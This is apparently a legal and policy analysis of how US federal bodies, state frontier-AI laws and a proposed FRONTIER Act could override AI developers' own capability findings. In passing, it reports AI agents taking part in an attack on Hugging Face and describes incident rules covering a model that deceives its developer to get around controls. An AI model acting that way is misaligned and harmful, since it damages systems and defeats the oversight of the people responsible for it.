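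About 20 partners got access to GPT‑5.6 Sol at first. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that the government had approved each one, and Altman reportedly told staff in a memo that approval was happening "customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* mentions only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which describes informing officials rather than getting their approval. Altman's memo is probably more reliable, since he had less reason to be diplomatic with his own employees.

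OpenAI had accepted this process, but in the same announcement it objected to government-controlled access becoming the "long-term default", arguing that this would keep the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It planned to make the model generally available within weeks.

The White House is not known to have cited any law for its request. Section 3(c) of the June order rules out a mandatory permit, but a company can still agree to something that works like one. OpenAI had a good reason to agree, because the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's models off the market two weeks earlier and could have sent OpenAI a similar letter.

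According to Gold's source, both OpenAI and the administration regarded GPT-5.6 as "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos, so this episode gives little evidence of what would happen if the two sides disagreed about a model's abilities. The government left in place OpenAI's own rating of High and pressured the company to change the release.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

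The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company commits to:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop the models from hacking systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
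- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". A company could pass this audit with a cyber threshold that the auditor considered far too high, as long as its tests and alarms worked as the company designed them. A more ambitious auditor might decide that monitoring which misses a dangerous capability isn't operating as intended. The text allows either approach, and the company chooses the auditor.

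Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or specify a common testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings could raise antitrust problems, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

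The auditors' reports go to the company's board. None of the four commitments requires the company to send anything to the government, so in this respect the Accord offers officials less than a CAISI agreement does.

Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. Victims suing over damage caused by a model could argue that a careful developer would have hired an outside auditor. That gives developers some incentive to comply, but a court would get involved only after the harm.

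Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal AI policy. After its first meeting in October, Clayton described a "protocol and path" for putting the Accord into practice, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The task force has 120 days to write a report, which should be due in February 2027. Its reported charter covers whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force can recommend this requirement but can't impose it.

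Congress could impose a compulsory review, and the politics changed in November 2026, when Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the main frontier AI bills was being rewritten and that a group of business leaders had called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. As of early December 2026, Congress is not known to have given any federal body that authority, and the White House is not known to have made its review compulsory.

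### Compulsory reporting under the Defense Production Act

The federal government has forced AI developers to hand over test results once before, under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president direct industry for national defence. Section 705 of the act lets the president demand reports and records, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's premises or property.

President Biden relied on the Act in Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023. The order required companies developing a powerful general-purpose model to report to the Commerce Department. It provisionally defined such a model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests, including attempts to make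 the model misbehave.

In January 2024, the Biden White House announced that it had used the Act to compel such reports. That September, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalised it. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and AGORA, an online archive of AI policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

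The revocation ended the reporting programme without repealing section 705, so a president could start a new one by executive order as long as this part of the Act, which Congress has to renew periodically, is in force. A developer might object that Congress wrote section 705 to learn whether industry could supply the armed forces, and that a chatbot's safety tests have little to do with this. The government would have a stronger answer than in 2023, because the military now uses these models and the most capable ones can attack hardened systems.

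Section 705 lets officials obtain a developer's results, but it doesn't attach any consequence to their disagreeing with those results. Someone who wilfully refuses to report faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large developer, though an executive would take the prison term seriously. The power to inspect "property" might be broad enough to let officials test a model themselves, but no administration is known to have tried this.

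The 2023 order would not have covered the hypothetical model, which was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. That threshold came from the order, not the Act, so a new order could set a lower one or use a measure of capability instead.

Section 101 of the Act lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence and make companies give priority to defence contracts. The argument that allocation includes deciding who can use a model looks weak, because the section restricts control over the civilian market to scarce and critical materials needed for defence, and a developer can serve the same model to millions of people at once. Using the power this way also wouldn't require any finding about what the model could do.

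### The Federal Trade Commission and deceptive claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act when a company misleads its customers, because Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company also needs a reasonable basis for any factual claim before making it.

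The FTC has used this power to dispute a company's claims about what its AI product can do. In 2025, it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence.

Workado had exaggerated its product's ability, whereas in a dispute over a capability threshold the FTC would have to show that a developer had understated its model's ability. The FTC could argue that calling a model incapable of serious cyberattacks is a factual claim that business customers rely on. The developer would answer that its determination is an honest expert judgment, and that customers don't choose models for their inability to hack.

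Broken promises would be easier to prove. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has treated a company that violates its own privacy policy as deceiving its customers, and the same reasoning could apply to a developer that violates its frontier framework. If a developer promised to test every major model for biological risks and then skipped the tests, the FTC wouldn't need to know what the model could do. The Accord adds some new promises, such as hiring an external auditor.

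If a developer litigated a case to the end, the FTC could make a formal finding about its model's capabilities. The commissioners can decide the facts after an administrative hearing, and a federal appeals court must accept their findings if substantial evidence supports them. Among existing federal powers, this is probably the best route to a formal ruling that a developer was wrong about its model. But it would take years, and most companies settle without admitting anything.

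The FTC's ruling would also be about the developer's statement. The FTC could order the developer to stop making the claim and seek civil penalties if the developer disobeyed the order, but it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. The developer wouldn't have to adopt the FTC's view in its own framework.

The FTC could try to challenge the release itself as unfair. It would have to show that the release causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that the benefits don't outweigh the injury. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency use this test against a hotel group with poor data security. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order that required a company to have reasonable security without specifying what that meant. An order to add "adequate safeguards" to a model might fail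 for the same reason.

The current FTC may not want to go that far. In 2024, the agency acted against Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate fake product reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the agency cancelled the order, citing the administration's policy of not burdening AI innovation. An agency unwilling to hold a company responsible for a tool that could write fake reviews would probably also hesitate to hold a developer responsible for a model that could write exploits.

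The FTC is nevertheless investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An FTC official confirmed the industry-wide probe to Reuters on 30 September 2026, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and answer written questions, so for now the probe yields information and puts some pressure on the companies. As of early December, the agency is not known to have filed a case as a result. Ferguson is also a vice chair of Clayton's task force, so he is helping to design federal AI policy while his agency investigates the companies that policy would affect.

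In the dispute over the hypothetical model, the FTC could demand the developer's test results and the outside tester's. The FTC would have a strong case if the developer had an internal result that agreed with the tester's and left it out of a public safety report. If both sides had tested in good faith and disagreed, the developer could probably show a reasonable basis for its claim. If the developer lost, it could comply by publishing less about its tests, unless another law required it to publish them.

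## State laws that bind developers to their own thresholds

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a frontier framework and comply with it. The developer still writes the capability thresholds and decides whether its model has reached them. But if the developer violates its framework or makes misleading claims about it, the state's attorney general can sue, and a court might have to decide whether the developer misjudged whether its model had reached a threshold.

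As of early December 2026, only California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays its most important duties until 2028.

### Who is covered

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, and a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

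SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to publish a framework. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents, publish basic information about each new model and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the section on penalties mentions only large frontier developers, so a start-up with little revenue could apparently lie about a very dangerous model without risking a fine under SB 53.

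The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same computation and revenue thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that California Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it.

### What the developer promises

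California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies and how it uses outside evaluators. The law doesn't set a threshold, a minimum test or a safety margin. New York's law requires a description "in detail", which might help against a very vague framework, but it doesn't set any of these either.

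The developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new frontier model. It must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can publish this information in a system card.

The developer can change its thresholds at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either. All three laws would therefore allow Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold, as long as the company published and explained it in time.

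Developers also have to report "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model, and harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Discovering that a model has crossed a capability threshold isn't an incident by itself. Even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not qualify unless the agents also deceived OpenAI in the way the definition describes, because nobody died and the losses weren't close to $1 billion.

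The three laws differ more on timing and penalties:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
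| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period can start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the report by declining to reach a conclusion.

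New York and Illinois also prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's ownership, addresses and contacts. Neither law lets officials refuse a filing because a model is dangerous, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a year.

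The New York office can make rules to implement the act and may consider extra reporting requirements. It might try to use this power to set thresholds, but a developer would have a good argument that the legislature left that choice to companies, since the act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer". In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions because a state agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature.

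### A dispute under SB 53

Suppose a large developer trains a model with 2×10^26 operations. In its framework, the developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that can automate attacks on well-defended computer systems. The developer tests the model, concludes that it is below this threshold and releases it without those safeguards. California's Attorney General receives contrary results from an outside tester and thinks the developer is wrong.

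The Attorney General could claim that the developer failed to comply with its framework. This would be easy to prove if the developer had promised in the framework to run expert attacks on a realistic target and never did. The court could find a violation without deciding what the model can do.

If the developer ran every test it had promised, the outcome of a case could depend on how its framework defines the threshold. If the framework requires safeguards for any model that *has* the ability, the Attorney General could argue that the model had it and that the company therefore had to apply the safeguards, whatever its staff believed. A judge would then have to decide whether the model had the ability. If the framework instead requires safeguards when an internal committee *concludes* that a model has the ability, the company would have complied even if the committee was mistaken.

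In practice, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* seems to make crossing a threshold depend on the company's own finding, because an internal committee and the company's leaders decide whether a model has reached it. The Attorney General could reply that the framework defines High and Critical by a model's abilities, which the model can have even if the committee wrongly finds that it doesn't. SB 53 doesn't settle which reading is correct, and that question probably matters more than anything else in the law for whether a court can overrule a capability finding.

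A dispute over similar wording arose in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity. It denied the allegation, calling the wording ambiguous and arguing that those safeguards were needed only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. Both sides agreed that the model should be treated as High but disagreed about what OpenAI had promised to do in that case.

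### False statements and good faith

The Attorney General could also claim that the developer made a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework.

The claim about catastrophic risk is harder to make in a cyber case. SB 53 requires a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. It covers a model that gives a person expert help with biological or other weapons of mass destruction, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight". A model that makes human hackers far more effective could therefore cross the developer's threshold without posing a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The developer's statement that it followed its own framework might be easier to challenge.

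In either case, the ban on false statements doesn't apply if the developer's statement was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". California courts usually expect the party relying on an exception to prove it. A company that tested its model very poorly could still lose, even if it honestly believed the model was safe.

The developer's model might refuse many questions in a test, and the developer might count each refusal as a failure, the opposite of OpenAI's choice for Astra. If the developer disclosed this scoring rule and had experts who considered it sensible, the exception would probably protect its statement, even if the Attorney General's experts disagreed. The exception would be much less likely to protect a developer that knew its model could complete the tasks once its refusals were removed and left that result out of its report.

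SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, so a developer that breaks a clear promise in its framework has violated the law even if it believed it was complying. But judges might be reluctant to punish an honest scientific disagreement, and the law lets them set the penalty according to the severity of the violation.

### What a court could order

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU could fine the same company up to 3%. The Attorney General might count several violations, for example one for the missing safeguards and another for a misleading report, but the total would probably stay small unless a court counted each day or each user as a separate violation, which SB 53 doesn't provide for.

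SB 53 also doesn't provide for an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) against a developer that breaks its framework. The law does provide for injunctions in the part that protects employees from retaliation, so the omission looks deliberate.

The Attorney General could also try suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers almost any unlawful business practice and allows injunctions. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, so a judge might be able to order the developer to apply the safeguards that its framework requires, or to suspend access until it had done so. The developer would argue that the legislature meant SB 53's modest penalty to be the only remedy. New York's Attorney General has a similar option under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, which allows injunctions against repeated or persistent illegality in business.

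If a court found that a model had crossed the developer's own threshold and ordered the company to act accordingly, that would come very close to an override. But the developer could then raise the threshold, publish a justification and ask the judge to lift the order. SB 53 has no rule to prevent this, though the developer would still owe penalties for the earlier violation and its justification would attract a lot of attention.

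New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts. California's act allows only the Attorney General to seek the penalty but does not expressly bar other suits. A customer that lost money might therefore sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, though a court could decide that the legislature wanted only the Attorney General to enforce these duties.

### A model below the floor

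The hypothetical model in the earlier sections used 6×10^24 operations in training, which is 6% of the compute threshold in these laws. If it is the developer's largest model, the company isn't a frontier developer in any of the three states. So the laws don't require it to have a framework, and an attorney general can't use them to enforce the one it published voluntarily.

Suppose instead that the developer is a large frontier developer because it has also trained a much larger model. The smaller model still isn't a frontier model, so the developer doesn't have to include it in its framework or publish a risk summary for it. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers only risks from frontier models. Even if the outside tester is right that the smaller model exceeds the cyber threshold, the Attorney General would have no obvious claim under SB 53.

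SB 53's whistleblower provisions define catastrophic risk to include risks from any foundation model, whatever its size. If a developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, its safety staff can also report a catastrophic danger from a smaller one to the Attorney General, and the company can't retaliate. But the Attorney General couldn't seek a penalty for the danger itself.

California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may be needed. The state's Department of Technology can't change the definitions itself, but it must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

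### What an Illinois auditor may conclude

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it and that only five senators voted against it.

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must retain an auditor that has experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result. It must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted documents, though it may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

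The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements on frameworks, risk reports and related duties. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Because the act requires the developer to comply with its framework, an auditor could conclude that the developer misapplied its own threshold. If the framework promised adequate tests, an auditor could probably also conclude that the tests were too weak to support the developer's finding.

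It would have less basis to conclude that the threshold itself was too high, because the developer is allowed to set it. The act also doesn't clearly entitle the auditor to test the model. "Materials" might include access to the model if the auditor can't check compliance without it, but a developer could insist that the word means documents and records.

A negative audit doesn't change the developer's finding or stop a release, and the developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The Attorney General could then use the report as evidence in a case for breach of the framework. This is probably the audit's main legal value, since an auditor with access to internal documents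 can find breaches that other outsiders can't see. But redactions could hide the most useful details, because the act gives the Attorney General access to the report "with redactions".

Illinois does not require developers to have a framework until 2028, but its ban on false statements has no separate start date, so the ban seems to apply a year earlier, from 1 January 2027.

### California's rules for auditors

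California added two laws in September 2026 that regulate the people who check AI developers. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations. These are private bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or terminating a designation, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report.

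The office of Senator McNerney, the author of SB 813, describes the bill's scheme as voluntary. Developers don't have to hire one of these organizations to release a model. If a developer hires one and it disagrees with the developer's capability finding, the bill gives that disagreement no legal effect. An audit is relevant in a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, but it doesn't decide the case.

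According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of the law would have had a state commission publish both minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced safety standards for assessing models. This could have given auditors a public standard to compare with a developer's own threshold. The enacted version replaced the commission with an existing agency, whose main job under the law is to decide who is qualified to assess models.

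The companion law, AB 1405, requires the agency to set up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits that the law covers. They must be independent of the companies they audit. The agency can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

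Together, the two laws may make it harder for a developer to buy a favourable opinion from an unqualified auditor. They would matter more if California later required audits, as Illinois has.

### The abandoned "unreasonable risk" standard

California and New York both considered a stronger rule that didn't depend on a developer's promises. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction.

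Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The objection has some merit, as the hypothetical model shows, but it applies more to the size threshold than to the unreasonable-risk standard. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, nevertheless kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and dropped the standard.

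New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers had agreed to change it, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the amendment to 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed the original article before that article took effect and replaced much of it with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

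The original act would also have covered a smaller model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for it cost more than $5 million. The amended act has no such rule. The hypothetical model could well have met the original test if its developer had made it by distillation, because the European Commission estimates that a training run less than twice as large costs tens of millions of euros.

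The best reason for dropping the standard is that nobody knows how to measure very precisely whether a frontier model's risk is unreasonable. Even OpenAI's thresholds for Critical biological capability are provisional. A developer could follow good methods, release its model and later have a judge find the risk unreasonable. It might also test less thoroughly if every worrying result could become evidence against the release. Developers of open models also object that they can't control what other people do with the weights.

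However, courts routinely apply vague standards of reasonable care. If a model causes a disaster, the victims can already sue its developer for negligence, and a jury may have to decide whether releasing the model was reasonable. The abandoned rule would have let the state raise that question before a disaster. The vagueness objection is also weaker for an injunction than for a penalty, because a court issuing an injunction tells the company what to do before anyone punishes it for disobeying.

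Enforcing developers' own promises gives them a legal incentive to keep those promises vague. A developer that writes precise thresholds and promises demanding tests gives the Attorney General many ways to prove a violation, while one that promises to "consider relevant evidence" gives almost none. Public criticism and customers may still push companies towards better frameworks. If a developer faithfully follows a weak framework, publishes accurate reports and releases a very dangerous model, none of the three laws lets the state stop it. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in the legislature's findings, which the Attorney General can't enforce.

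### The executive order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, to reduce state regulation of AI. He directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. He also called for a federal statute, which Congress would have to pass, to displace many state AI laws.

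The order named a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination as an example of the problem and didn't mention SB 53. It also didn't cancel any state law. A federal statute, or a regulation that a statute authorises, can displace a state law, but an executive order can't.

Several states kept legislating. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. In September 2026, the official digest of California's SB 813 still described SB 53 as existing law.

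The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. To defeat SB 53 in court, the task force would need a legal ground beyond the president's disapproval. It could argue that the law interferes with interstate commerce, since the largest developers serve customers everywhere. But SB 53 treats Californian and out-of-state companies alike, and in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states.

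The First Amendment is probably a more serious threat to SB 53, because the law compels companies to publish their views about catastrophic risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't require social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. A developer could argue that its thresholds are also opinions on a controversial subject. California would reply that a model's ability to write a working exploit is a fact about product safety, and that states have long required companies to disclose such facts.

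That argument could also affect the dispute over a capability finding. If courts treat the finding as a statement of fact, California can more easily require the developer to publish it, and the Attorney General can more easily prove it false. If they treat it as an opinion, the developer has a stronger constitutional defence and claim to the good-faith exception.

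## Bills in Congress that would let government overrule a developer

No federal statute clearly lets officials stop an AI model because of what it can do, but several bills in Congress would. The most detailed, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Other proposals would involve a federal judge, the Department of Homeland Security or the National Security Agency (NSA).

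As of early December 2026, neither chamber is known to have passed any of these bills. Any that haven't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require of developers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

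Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, as in the state laws. The developer's duties depend on its size:

- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new frontier model.
- A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. It must also publish a frontier framework, comply with it and hire an auditor every year.
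- A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organization that the government has licensed.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frontier frameworks. The requirements would have to address how a developer identifies its risk thresholds and assesses its models against them.

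An ambitious Under Secretary might use this power to require every developer to set its cyber threshold at or below a certain level. Developers would object that the bill refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer" and that the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow". The Under Secretary could probably dictate how clearly developers define their thresholds, but the power to choose those thresholds is less certain.

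The bill would also make a developer's promises easier to enforce than in California. If a large developer violated its framework, the US Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, which California's SB 53 doesn't provide for. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation for each day it continued. State attorneys general could bring the same cases if they opted in to receive the federal reports. As under the state laws, a developer could change its thresholds, but the new framework would have to meet the federal minimum.

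### The verifier's test

The verifier of a very large developer would have access to unredacted documents, staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary on whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

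This test could be quite permissive. Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce $5 billion in benefits and thinks it has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is a fifth of the expected benefits. On this arithmetic, the verifier would have to accept the risk. But the bill doesn't prescribe a formula, so another verifier could give extra weight to very large losses and reject the same model on the same test results.

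The bill doesn't clearly require a developer to follow its verifier's recommendations if it disagrees with them. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The developer must then send that opinion to the Under Secretary. The bill penalises a developer for failing to respond or for misleading the Under Secretary, but it doesn't expressly penalise refusing a recommended fix. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might allow compulsory fixes, although the phrase appears in a passage about licensing verifiers.

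Verifiers would have some reason to be strict. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution. But the developer would choose its verifier from the licensed firms, and the bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

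### From referral to emergency order

If a verifier finds a serious and urgent problem, Sections 5 and 8 of the bill provide a route to an emergency order:

1. The verifier decides that a model's mitigation is inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary may make a preliminary determination and issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there isn't time.
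3. The developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of receiving the application.
4. The Secretary may issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. This requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with the facts and the main reasons. The Secretary can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time but must make a new finding each time.

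The Secretary doesn't have to act on a referral and can issue an order without one. Only the biggest developers would have verifiers, but an emergency order could cover any frontier developer, including a small company with a very large model.

The Secretary could issue a final order only while the provisional order was in force, which would leave little room for delay. If a developer applied for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order. An order could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding.

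Like California's SB 53, the bill sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. It also covers help with a cyber weapon when a person carries out the attack, which SB 53 does not.

A developer might argue, as Anthropic did in June, that other companies' models could already do the same thing. The bill is unclear on whether this defence would work. It covers only assistance that "is not publicly available", which seems to help the developer. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is accessible from a source other than a foundation model, so a rival's chatbot wouldn't satisfy that exclusion.

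An emergency order could stop a model's development, release or internal use, or allow any of these only for certain people or purposes, or with certain safeguards. It would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid the order by adjusting the model and renaming it.

The Secretary's finding would be closer to an override than anything in current US law. It would be an official judgment about a model's danger, with stated reasons, that would bind the developer even if the developer's own tests suggested otherwise. But the finding would concern catastrophic risk, not the levels in the developer's framework, so the Secretary could suspend a model that was below every threshold in that framework, and the developer could keep its original determination. A model that had crossed a threshold might also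 have safeguards good enough to make an order unnecessary.

### Proof, courts and penalties

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Anthropic got much less than that in June. But the Secretary would choose the hearing officer and make the final decision, and the bill doesn't define adequate evidence. Federal contracting rules, which use the same standard for suspending a contractor, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If a court used that definition, one credible test result might be enough.

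The bill also requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before making a formal finding, but only if the department has published relevant methods. That would give a Secretary who wanted more discretion a reason not to publish methods, although published methods would make an order easier to defend.

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and then appeal to the DC Circuit. The court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. As in the EU, judges would normally check the official's reasoning, not decide a technical dispute anew. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

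Before a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, no court could review whether it had met the bill's requirements. The June export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and an order that short could avoid ordinary judicial review. The bill does prevent the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on substantially the same facts.

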